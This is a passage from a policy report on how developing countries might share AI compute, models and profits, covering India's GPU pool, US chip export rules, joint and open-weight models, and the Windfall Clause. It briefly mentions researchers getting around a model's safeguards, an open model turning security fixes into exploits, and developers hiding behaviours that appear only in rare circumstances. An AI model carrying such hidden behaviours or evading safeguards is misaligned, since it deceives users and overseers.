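Takshashila suggests that bureaucracy may be the cause. A researcher normally needs an h-index of at least 5, meaning at least five papers with five or more citations each. Start-ups need official recognition and experience with AI. Requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours get automatic approval once a month, while a committee reviews larger ones. These rules keep out frivolous requests, but they also exclude many young researchers, whom a public pool should arguably help first. They may also explain why more than half the chips were unused even as the programme's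 head foresaw a shortage.

More chips will need more electricity and cooling. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a tension between India's ambitions for its own compute and the limits of its water supply and power grid. An international pool could put its machines in places with more water and power to spare, while a national pool can only choose sites within its own borders.

India has proposed extending the idea to other countries through Maitri, a platform for sharing access to compute, data and models, which countries could adopt and change to suit themselves. Maitri is a Hindi word for friendship, and stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian official, chaired the working group behind it with Kenya and Egypt. He presented the proposal at India's AI summit in February 2026, in a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Building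 Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026).

Garg described Maitri as voluntary, non-binding and modular. A state that joined would give up almost nothing and could take only the parts it liked, but for the same reason it would have no right to any time on Indian GPUs. Judging by India's own figures, an easy first commitment would be to offer other countries some of the GPU hours its users leave idle. Even 1,000 of the unused GPUs would provide several million hours a year. However, India would have to pay the subsidy for foreign users and could want the chips back as soon as domestic demand rose.

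### How much compute Africa needs

At the same summit session, the technology entrepreneur Shikoh Gitau estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5 per cent of that. In February, her company was still negotiating with UNDP Italy, part of the UN's development agency, for 1.5 million hours. The arrangement would provide computing credits and would not involve a jointly owned centre.

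Gitau wanted to replace vague requests for "more GPUs" with a number that donors could act on. Her estimate of 2.5 million GPU-hours a year is small. About 285 GPUs could supply it if they ran all year, or about 410 if they were busy 70 per cent of the time. The chips in use in India's pool would supply it in a week, and at Indian prices it would cost less than $2.5 million a year. Gitau expects the need to grow to 7.5 million hours over three years. Even if that meant 7.5 million every year, fewer than 900 GPUs running nonstop could provide it.

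The estimate therefore probably covers a limited group of users, such as researchers and start-ups, and leaves out what hospitals and ministries would need if they ran large models all day. Gitau's 5 per cent is a share of the computing hours, whereas the similar figure in UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs* is a share of people.

If her estimate is roughly right for current users, a huge regional centre would be a mistake. Martin Tisné, who leads the public-interest AI organisation Current AI, warned the same audience about "white elephant" data centres left underused because a country lacks suitable data, models or skills. In *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low and Middle Income Countries (LMICs)*, Kerimi (2025) makes a similar point about the gap in the market, asking "is there a market in the gap?" Credits can show how many people would use a centre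 before anyone builds one, but they may understate demand, since a hospital won't rely on computing hours that could run out next year.

Nigeria ranks highest in Gitau's index of demand, but its power infrastructure and institutions are weak for an investment of this kind. It might do better to pay for machines in a neighbouring country, as long as it gets firm rights to use them.

Distance is less of an obstacle to sharing compute than some participants thought. Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance argued that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make sharing impractical for countries as far apart as India and Indonesia. Such delays could matter for controlling a robot or holding a spoken conversation, but they hardly matter for training a model, testing one overnight or summarising a stack of court records. Seow also suggested that organisations combine their orders to get lower prices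 from cloud companies, which would give them some of the financial benefits of a pool without a shared facility.

### Why cheap electricity attracts few customers

Many countries with plenty of cheap power hope to host data centres for foreign customers. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin 2026), tests their prospects with a trade model covering 85 countries. In the model, the cost of computing depends on electricity, hardware and the data centre itself, and each country's capacity limits how much it can sell. Lokshin removed the effect of energy subsidies, because a government that sells power below cost pays part of the customer's bill without making computing cheaper to produce.

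Two barriers then separate the seller from a foreign buyer. One is the delay in sending data over long distances, which adds a cost to inference but not to training. Economists call this an "iceberg" cost, as if part of the cargo melted on the way. The other is a "sovereignty premium", the extra cost of buying from a country that the buyer distrusts. It differs between each pair of countries, so a German bank might accept computing from Canada at a price it would refuse from Central Asia. In simplified form,

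delivered price = production cost × (1 + cost of delay) × (1 + sovereignty premium).

Production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20 per cent. Hardware accounts for roughly 90 per cent of the cost, and its price is much the same everywhere, so even very cheap electricity saves little. If a centre abroad can produce for 85 cents what costs a dollar at home, a sovereignty premium of 18 per cent raises its price to just over a dollar and removes the advantage, even with no cost of delay. When Lokshin included these premiums in the model, distrust between developing countries and OECD buyers eliminated nearly all the exports.

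Finance has a similar effect, because a large American cloud company can raise money much more cheaply than a local firm in a developing country. Lokshin calculates that a gap of ten percentage points in the cost of capital adds about $0.29 to each GPU-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. A centre running 1,000 GPUs all year would pay about $2.5 million more.

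Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in the industry. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most such investment among developing economies, although they rank in the middle on cost. This fits Lokshin's explanation, but all three also have much larger economies than Kyrgyzstan, and companies may have gone there for local customers. Some of the model's inputs also depend on judgement. *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) describes an index of grid reliability that combines governance ratings with Lokshin's own scores for grid quality. The narrow range of production costs is a firmer result than the near disappearance of exports, because it follows largely from the price of hardware.

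A country that hopes to host shared compute should therefore prioritise dependable electricity over cheap electricity. Customers will want long-term power contracts, stable regulation and data-protection rules that courts enforce against the government. A host could also sign up neighbours that already trust it as co-owners before buying the chips. In Lokshin's model, the distrust is between developing countries and rich buyers, so a regional centre might avoid the worst of it, though some neighbours trust each other less than they trust a distant supplier.

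A co-owned centre could also borrow for less than a local firm if a development bank lent to it or richer members guaranteed its debts. That might save more than moving the centre to the member with the cheapest electricity.

Keeping the chips in use would save more still. Because hardware costs the same whether people use it or not, a centre with 40 per cent of its chips in use pays more than twice as much for each useful hour as a centre using all of them. No country in Lokshin's model has electricity cheap enough to make up for the difference.

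### American control over chips

Even a well-run centre with customers needs permission to buy its chips. The United States controls exports of most advanced AI chips, including many made in Taiwan, because they depend on American technology. Its latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, while the Commerce Department was still inviting comments. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the rule would significantly increase scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres abroad.

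The rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier plan to ration chips by country that the US government said in May 2025 it would not enforce. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the removed parts include a planned export category for AI model weights. The rule also restores licence requirements for three existing groups of countries, which include China, the Gulf states and much of Central Asia. Kyrgyzstan would therefore need to get American approval as well as find customers.

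Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because the US government fears the chips could end up in China. Qualifying buyers and users with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company could therefore bring chips to São Paulo without a licence, but a data centre there owned by several Latin American governments would need one. This makes it easier for Brazil to rent American machines than to own a share of a computing pool.

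Another part of the rule applies anywhere in the world and depends on a data centre's customers. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100s at roughly 15,800 units each. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a centre can't buy chips for local universities and then freely rent them to a Chinese developer. Centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue.

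The rule could cause trouble inside a pool because it counts "linked data centres" together if they share resources and balance work as a single system, as an efficient regional network would. Suppose three countries link their centres and each rents 300 H100s to a Chinese company. Together they would pass the limit, though none would alone. One member's contract could then put the others' chip supplies at risk, so members would need a common policy on Chinese customers. The rule may therefore force them to choose jointly between Washington and Beijing, a choice states often join a pool to avoid.

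A jointly owned centre could keep working for years after a dispute with Washington, because refusing a licence does not switch off chips that are already running. It would still fall behind and eventually run short of spare parts. In that respect, it offers much better protection than credits or an API. That protection would weaken if future chips allowed remote control. T20 Brasil, the group of think tanks that advised Brazil's G20 presidency in 2024, proposed a G20 agreement on compute that would prohibit remote control without consensus.

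The G20 has an advantage here because the United States, China and several possible hosts of regional centres all belong to it. A regional agreement can decide how computing time is shared, but the United States must be party to any agreement that settles whether the chips are delivered. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) proposed combining technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. The Oxford institute that published it followed with *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20* in September 2026.

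### Packages from governments and companies

A state can accept a ready-made package of chips, data centres, models and support from one foreign supplier instead of joining a pool. The United States promotes such packages through its AI exports programme. *America's AI Exports Program*, by the Washington think tank IFP, recommends that the government address foreign concerns about sovereignty, where necessary, with data centres inside the buyer's country and confidential computing. It also recommends that packages include tools for buyers to evaluate models themselves, and basic security conditions where a country gets direct access to a large amount of advanced compute.

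These measures would give a buyer real protection against spying and help it regulate what it has bought, but they would do less to help it switch suppliers. Leicht explains in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that suppliers want to make switching harder, for instance by selling bundles built around their own chips. A ministry that has written its software for one company's chips may have to rewrite much of it to use another's. Leicht argues that OpenAI can call its Stargate data centres abroad "sovereign" because they offer the buyer far more than an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, but that they often leave the buyer exposed to foreign pressure.

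China's offer is harder to measure. The World Bank reports that Chinese cloud providers have gained ground in recent years, especially in East Asia and the Pacific, but most countries still rely heavily on American ones. China has far less compute than the United States, so it probably has less to spare for large foreign projects. A Chinese package can still give a buyer a second bid to negotiate with. If it includes Chinese chips, it also reduces the buyer's exposure to American licences, though it creates a similar dependence on Beijing.

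The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is trying to become a supplier of computing power. *Scarcity is driving AI innovation outside Silicon Valley* describes its plan to rent AI infrastructure to countries that cannot build their own, and its agreement with the United States on a 5-gigawatt campus. Customers might find the UAE friendlier than Washington, but they would depend on both governments, since the UAE needs American chips.

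Lokshin lists several other large projects at very different stages. The table's figures for India and Africa date from February 2026.

| Project | Type | Announced | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's public pool | National | More than 38,000 GPUs | 15,114 GPUs in use |
| African credits | Regional | 1.5 million GPU-hours | Under negotiation with UNDP Italy |
| Armenia | Private investment | 50,000 GPUs, as part of a $4 billion investment | Being deployed in mid-2026 |
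| Stargate Argentina | OpenAI proposal | $25 billion | Proposed |
| US–Emirati campus | Bilateral | 5 gigawatts | Partial operation expected by 2030 |

The two schemes meant for public users are small compared with the commercial ones. Armenia's project alone would have more GPUs than India's whole public pool, though Armenian universities won't necessarily be able to use the project's GPUs.

### When a package leaves more control than a pool

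A bilateral package can leave a state with more control than a pool if the state owns the machines, keeps them at home and is free to run any model on them. It then decides alone how to use the computing time. In a pool, it might have a tenth of the votes, and its hospitals' work might wait behind a neighbour's research. A package can also be faster to arrange, and under the November rule an American company may be able to supply chips to places where a regional body would need a licence. These advantages are greatest for countries such as India or Brazil, which are large enough to make suppliers compete and to keep their own data centres busy.

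A small country buying computing power alone is likely to get a contract that lets the supplier operate the machines, choose the models and end the agreement, because no supplier needs its business very much. If it joins a pool, it gives up some decisions to its neighbours but gains a vote, a share in the hardware and the bargaining power of a larger customer. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, favour pooled finance among Global South countries partly because the cost of entry is so high for each of them.

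A pool offers no such gain if its members merely buy a foreign package together. If one American company runs the regional centre with its own chips and models, each member state depends on that company as much as it would have alone, and must also make decisions jointly with the others. Members would do better to own the hardware, use software that works on more than one kind of chip, and keep copies of open-weight models that any of them could run elsewhere.

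A state could keep a few dozen GPUs at home for hospitals and emergency services, use the regional pool to adapt and test models, and rent foreign machines for work it could do without. Running the small domestic system would cost more per hour than buying the same service abroad, and for much of the year the extra money would seem wasted. But the system's engineers would learn to install and repair models, and a country also needs people with those skills to make much use of its share in a pool.

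## Models built jointly or released openly

A state with its own chips and engineers still needs a model. If it uses a foreign company's model through an API, the company or its government can withdraw the model, as the United States did in June 2026. A state can reduce that risk by building a model with other states or downloading one whose developer has released the weights.

### A joint model for middle powers

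The Paris Peace Forum memo of November 2025 makes a detailed case to middle powers, which it calls "AI bridge powers", for building models jointly. It names no founding members. Most of the computing capacity it counts is European, and most of its 29 authors work in Europe or Canada, though one is a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government.

An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, explains the economics of the same proposal. It compares training a model to writing a book, and using the model to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so ten countries that share one save a great deal. The cost of running the model depends on how many people use it, and each country can run its own copy. This division suits states that want domestic control. They would have to agree on how to train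 the model, but each could run it on its own machines and decide whether its courts or schools may use it.

The memo expects members to train on existing or planned public computers. Germany's Jupiter has 24,000 GPUs, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The gigafactories would have roughly 2.5 per cent of that if each chip matched an H100. Newer chips would raise the share, but the world's total will also have grown by 2027.

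Members could link machines in several countries through federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and sends the others only the changes to the model. A health ministry could then contribute to training without sending patient records abroad. GENCI, France's national computing agency, is working on federated learning with the University of Bristol. However, linking distant sites slows training. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. The Paris memo also calls for a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members, to bring enough good researchers together. Many members would therefore send money and staff to another country's data centre.

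Recruiting researchers may be harder than acquiring chips. The memo reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left those countries for American companies, so it describes the pool the project could recruit from but is weak evidence of how many would join. The memo suggests that high salaries, large computers and a commitment to responsible development could attract them.

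### What it would cost

The memo projects the price of the leading training run and the leading computing cluster in each year, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These prices are for one run and one cluster. According to the memo, leading companies may pay for several in a year, and they currently spend far more than these figures. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for computing power and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, it spends the price of the memo's 2026 cluster in under two months. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Part of this money pays for serving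 customers, which the members of a partnership would do separately, but the rest has to cover much more than final training runs.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If the same ratio held, the memo's $1.1 billion run for 2026 would imply a yearly research budget of about $11 billion. The EU commitments the memo counts on total a little over €20 billion, while a single one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

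Still, the final run may be cheaper than the memo assumes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations would take about 70 million GPU-hours, or around $140 million at $2 an hour. Public supercomputers could manage a run of that size. Jupiter, for example, could finish in about four months if each of its GPUs matched an H100 and the machine did nothing else.

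A partnership could therefore probably afford to train a strong model once it knew how. Finding out how costs more than the training itself, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns which methods work at the frontier could repeat them for a fraction of the original cost. That would favour a partnership willing to stay some months behind the frontier.

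The memo rejects this strategy. It argues that the leaders would earn the profits that fund the next model, that weaker AI would make a country's whole economy less efficient, and that even followers need constant subsidies. These are good reasons for a country that hopes to compete with American AI companies, but they matter less to one that mainly wants its hospitals and tax offices to keep working if a supplier withdraws. The memo itself notes that a partnership that never reached the frontier would still produce trained engineers, datasets and useful infrastructure.

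### Rights to the finished model

The memo lets the founding members decide what to do with the finished model. That choice matters more for domestic control than where they train it. They could license the model, run it from a central facility, release it openly, or combine these; the memo assumes licensing as an illustration. If a central facility runs the model, a member that quarrels with the others could lose access as suddenly as Anthropic's foreign customers did, whereas a member that receives the weights under licence keeps a working copy.

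Members might have equal rights, or rights that increase with the money, machines, data or staff they contribute. Small members would prefer equal rights and large members would prefer rights based on contributions, much as in a pool of computing hours. The memo proposes that appointed managers run the project under the members' supervision, because seeking consensus has slowed some earlier multinational projects. A government that joined would probably have no veto over, for example, what the model learns to refuse, but it could adapt its own copy afterwards.

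The memo also argues that a group of states with different interests would find it harder to decide to withhold a model than a single government would. This is plausible for a large cut-off that would hurt several members' trade. The difficulty of reaching agreement offers less protection to a small member that has annoyed all the others.

A jointly owned project would still depend on the United States, because it would train its models on chips that American companies design. The memo concedes this and says that reducing the dependence would take separate investment in semiconductors. The US government could not switch off a finished model running on a member's own machines, but it could refuse to license chips for training the next one.

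### MAGIC and American-led projects

Some other proposals for joint development would reduce the number of frontier developers. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, broadly means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Members would forbid training runs above a set size everywhere else and deny AI chips to states that stayed out. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and build stronger ones only if it could show that the first were safe.

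Any state could join MAGIC, and all members would share the benefits. The first benefits would probably be scientific results such as new medicines, because MAGIC could begin with narrow AI systems built for particular research tasks. Every member could have these results, since sharing them costs almost nothing. But Hausenloy and colleagues accept that broad membership conflicts with security, so they suggest that many states take part in the ban and only a few in the most advanced research. A Global Majority state would then give up the right to develop advanced AI in return for whatever the facility considered safe to release.

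The ban might also reach further into domestic policy than its purpose suggests. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a limit of 10^24 operations, which they expect to lower as algorithms improve. The IAIO scheme would only require a licence at that level. Under the ban, a regional university that trained a large language model from scratch could therefore be breaking the law. The paper does not address whether states would agree to such a ban.

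Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI companies. The allies could include Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Canada. They would share the cost and contribute things the United States needs, such as Dutch chip-making equipment and Taiwanese factories. The computers would be in the United States, under American security rules. Washington would probably make the final decisions, though allies could object or leave. Belfield compares this to the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which allies have limited access and the United States gets the new capabilities first.

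The allies could use the finished model through a central API, or a licensed body in each country could receive the weights. Belfield likens the second option to an enrichment plant that supplies uranium to nuclear power stations. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the model or trained it to do something dangerous. Under this option, an ally would be safer from a sudden cut-off than with an API, but less free to adapt the model than with an ordinary open-weight release.

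Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is more specific about non-members. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough for most decisions, but major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Other countries "in good standing" would receive shares in the project, and the rest would lose all AI-related trade.

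| Project | Who decides | What a Global Majority state could get | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris memo | Managers under the members' supervision | Membership if it has AI resources, otherwise perhaps a research partnership | Money, staff, data or computing power |
| MAGIC | An international body | Membership and a share of the results | The right to train advanced models |
| Belfield's partnership | The United States | Undecided | Early access to the newest chips, which would go to the project first |
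| Forethought's project | Shareholders, with an American majority | Shares, or an invitation to join later | Whatever good standing requires |

India or Brazil might have enough researchers and computing power to bargain for membership of the Paris project. Most Global Majority countries do not, and would deal with any of these projects as customers or recipients. Belfield's only discussion of what they should receive is a footnote that leaves their bargaining power and the terms of a possible deal to further research. The American-led projects would handle the most dangerous models, so they would have the strongest reasons to keep the weights from countries they did not fully trust.

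### What a state gains by holding the weights

A state can download an open-weight model without anyone else's approval. The developer can't switch off a copy on the state's own machines, hospitals can keep patient records on site, and local engineers can train the model further on their country's languages and laws. Even a state with no chips benefits, because several cloud companies can host the same model, and a ministry that has a dispute with one can move to another without changing models.

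In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model, and three days later it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights could spread the model far beyond the machines Moonshot controls. Customers Moonshot could not serve would then be able to use the model elsewhere.

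Someone still has to supply the chips to run these models. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, it would fill 3,000 gigabytes, or 38 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, with almost no room left for users' requests. Forty H100s running all year would use about 350,000 GPU-hours. If Gitau's estimate for Africa is right, that is nearly three times what the users she counted can now get in a year. Engineers can compress the model to half that size, usually with some loss of quality, and one copy can serve many people at once. But a poor country would probably still have to share a copy with its neighbours or rent machines abroad.

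A ministry that runs its own copy of an open-weight model would also need people to maintain it. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic built a filter and installed it for every user. The ministry would have to learn about such a flaw, find or build a fix, and install it itself. It also couldn't rebuild the model from the weights alone, because they don't include the training data or the results of the experiments that preceded the final run.

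Licences can restrict what a state does with a model it has downloaded. The Paris memo points out that Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids most military uses, and concludes that defence planning and critical infrastructure should not rely on such models. A ban on military use is less of a problem for a hospital system, but its lawyers should check for limits on commercial use before a private clinic adopts the same software.

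### How far behind open models are

Another objection in the memo is that open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap on 3 December 2026 with an index that puts older and newer models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day when a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

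| Model | Score | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 175 days | 177 days |

A state that downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December therefore got a model roughly as capable as the best public closed model of three months earlier. Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was about six months behind. A government that won't use Chinese models for political or security reasons is currently about three months further behind as a result.

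These lags are similar to earlier ones. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in a series Meta released in 2024, was 71 days behind when it came out, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. The Paris memo put the lag at more than six months in one passage and at three months for certain capabilities in another. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible.

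A downloaded model falls further behind each day until a better one replaces it, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days in the 29 days after its release. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the real frontier could be longer. This matters little for many public services, because a model that could summarise court records well in September can still do so in December. It matters more for a cyber defence agency, because an attacker with a newer model may find weaknesses that the agency's model misses.

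### Misuse, and what Moonshot removed

Anyone, including criminals, can download an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. In October 2026, a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page described how one such model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. The model produced attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

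Moonshot tried to reduce this danger by removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, which doubled the number of tasks it failed. Its predecessor had scored only 33 per cent, so general improvements in the model evidently added much more hacking ability than the removal took away.

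Removing the material probably discourages some careless or unskilled attackers. A determined attacker could train it back into the model, because anyone can retrain an open model, whether a clinic teaching it Kiswahili or a criminal teaching it to break into networks. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and add a filter within weeks. Removing the material may also make Kimi less useful to a small country's cyber defence agency, which needs some of the same skills as an attacker.

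States could agree that developers of the most capable models should give the weights to testing institutes in several countries a month before publishing them, so that defenders can use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities. Each state would still decide for itself how to use the model. Everyone who depends on open releases would have to wait another month, and the agreement would need China's cooperation because the leading open-weight developer is Chinese.

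The Paris memo predicts a harsher response, in which national security agencies press frontier states to stop open releases of the most capable models. Such pressure had not ended these releases by December 2026. If it did, countries would keep the models they had already downloaded but lose access to the later improvements that make this outside option so valuable.

### Smaller models and shared resources

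Most public services don't need a model with trillions of parameters. In September 2025, Nigeria's government launched N-ATLAS, a language model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. Its developers adapted an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which is small enough to run on a single GPU. Using an existing model saved them the cost of training one from scratch and let them concentrate on collecting text and speech in languages that foreign companies had neglected.

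N-ATLAS still inherits the weaknesses of an American model, along with its licence terms. Under Belli's test, sovereignty depends on whether Nigerians could move their work to another base model. They probably could, because they can reuse the language data they collected to adapt a newer model from Amazon or Moonshot. A government that pays for a local model should therefore make sure it owns the data and can publish or reuse it.

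Patent pools could remove a different obstacle, the need to negotiate with each patent owner separately. In a pool, several owners license their inventions together on common terms. This might help a company that wants to build AI into a medical device, for example, but it would do little to help a country train a frontier model. As the Paris memo notes, frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets, and a company could put every patent it owns into a pool without revealing how it trains its models. Members of the partnership the memo proposes would therefore share trade secrets as well as patents.

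Governments have so far agreed on open resources only in general and voluntary terms. The declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026, which both the United States and China endorsed, supports open-source AI where appropriate. It also takes note of a voluntary charter on wider access to basic AI resources and of plans for shared collections of testing tools and successful applications. The collections could save a small ministry from designing its own tests or repeating another country's mistakes. Neither the charter nor the collections oblige any developer to release a model, or any government to provide the chips to run one.

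### Whether reliance on Chinese models is a new dependency

The best open-weight model, Kimi, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, so a country that turns to open models to escape American control may come to rely on a Chinese company. How much power this gives China depends on how the country runs the model. A ministry that uses Kimi through Moonshot's API is as exposed to being cut off as Anthropic's customers were in June, and Chinese law governs the company that processes its data. If the ministry runs the weights on its own or a local company's machines, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can cut it off. But countries without chips will find the API easiest to use, so openness may protect the poorest users least.

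A downloaded model can also carry its developer's choices. The Paris memo warns that foreign models embed foreign values through the choice of training texts and of what the model should refuse to do. A school that uses a Chinese model might get evasive answers about Chinese politics, and an American model has its own biases. Local engineers who have the weights can test for such problems and train some of them away, which an API allows only within the supplier's limits. The engineers may not find everything, particularly if a developer has deliberately hidden a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

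The state depends more lastingly on future releases. Krywko explains that Moonshot gives its weights away partly because this helps it compete with American companies, and it could stop if that reason disappeared or Beijing objected. The state would lose ground gradually. If releases from every country stopped while frontier models kept improving, a state with Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind after a year, but its services would still be running. Holding the weights greatly reduces *L* in the earlier calculation because the state has time to look for a replacement.

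Ergo also offers an alternative to Chinese models. It is only about three months behind Kimi and, at 1.1 trillion parameters, needs far fewer chips. A ministry that keeps its software compatible with both models and tests the backup every year can treat Chinese models as one option among several. The United States might still ask a country to limit its work with Chinese companies, as in the Emirati agreement. A country that already had Ergo working could accept such a condition with less disruption.

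Free models also make it harder to justify a joint project that would cost billions of dollars a year and might finish no closer to the frontier than Kimi. Middle powers could begin with a cheaper version of the Paris plan, jointly testing, repairing and adapting the best open-weight models and learning how to continue training them in case releases stop. This would keep together the engineers they would need to build a frontier model of their own, although it would not produce one. Any Global Majority country with a few good engineers and some language data could contribute from the start.

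## Sharing the money

Testing and adapting an open-weight model takes engineers, data and chips, which a government could buy if it had the money. Companies and states that profit from AI could therefore share the proceeds as well as their models and machines. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who played no part in creating it. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues more narrowly that generative AI draws value from training data that people produced over centuries, and that sharing profits would partly compensate them.

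Neither argument settles who should collect the money or who should spend it. The main options divide those powers differently:

| Method | Who collects | Who spends | Effect on national power over taxes and budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on AI companies' profits or revenue | An international fund, or the companies' home governments on its behalf | The fund | A compulsory levy takes some taxing power from the home state; a voluntary one takes none |
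| Tax where users live | The users' own government | The same government | The state uses its own taxing power, within the limits of its treaties |
| Shares in AI companies | An international fund, as a shareholder | The fund, or governments that receive its dividends | No tax changes, but states that pay for the shares have less to spend at home |
| Contributions to a development fund | The fund's administrator | Recipients, on projects the fund approves | Donors choose what to give; recipients choose within the fund's purposes |

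A frontier state could also tax its AI companies in the usual way and increase its foreign aid. This needs no new institution and leaves its parliament in full control of the budget, so recipients could not count on the money after the next election.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known plan for sharing AI profits asks companies to commit before they have any. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies voluntarily sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. O'Keefe later wrote *Chips for Peace*. The payment depends on the company's profits as a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, and works like income tax bands:

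| Profits as a share of GWP | Share of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.4 trillion and 20 per cent of the rest, which comes to about $488 billion for the year.

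A company might agree to this because the promise costs little as long as huge profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1 per cent chance of such profits and put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. American courts judge a gift by what managers could expect when they made it, so a cheap promise is also easier to defend if shareholders challenge it. Both advantages shrink as large profits become more likely. If the chance were 20 per cent and nothing else changed, the expected cost would be about $13 billion. The easiest time for the leading companies to sign has probably passed.

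An early promise can also be abandoned when keeping it becomes expensive. Dennis and colleagues recount that OpenAI originally had a similar rule, under which investors' returns above a cap would go to a non-profit. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

Critics have asked why governments should not simply tax the windfall, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. They would let companies pay less under the clause if it and the tax together took too much. But the clause needs the consent of individual companies rather than a political majority, and it can send money abroad, which national taxes mostly don't. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies would use accounting tricks to avoid paying. Careful drafting would stop some of this, but someone would still have to sue a company that chose to break its promise, and a poor country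 might struggle to do so unless the contract gave it that right.

### Why a profit trigger would collect nothing today

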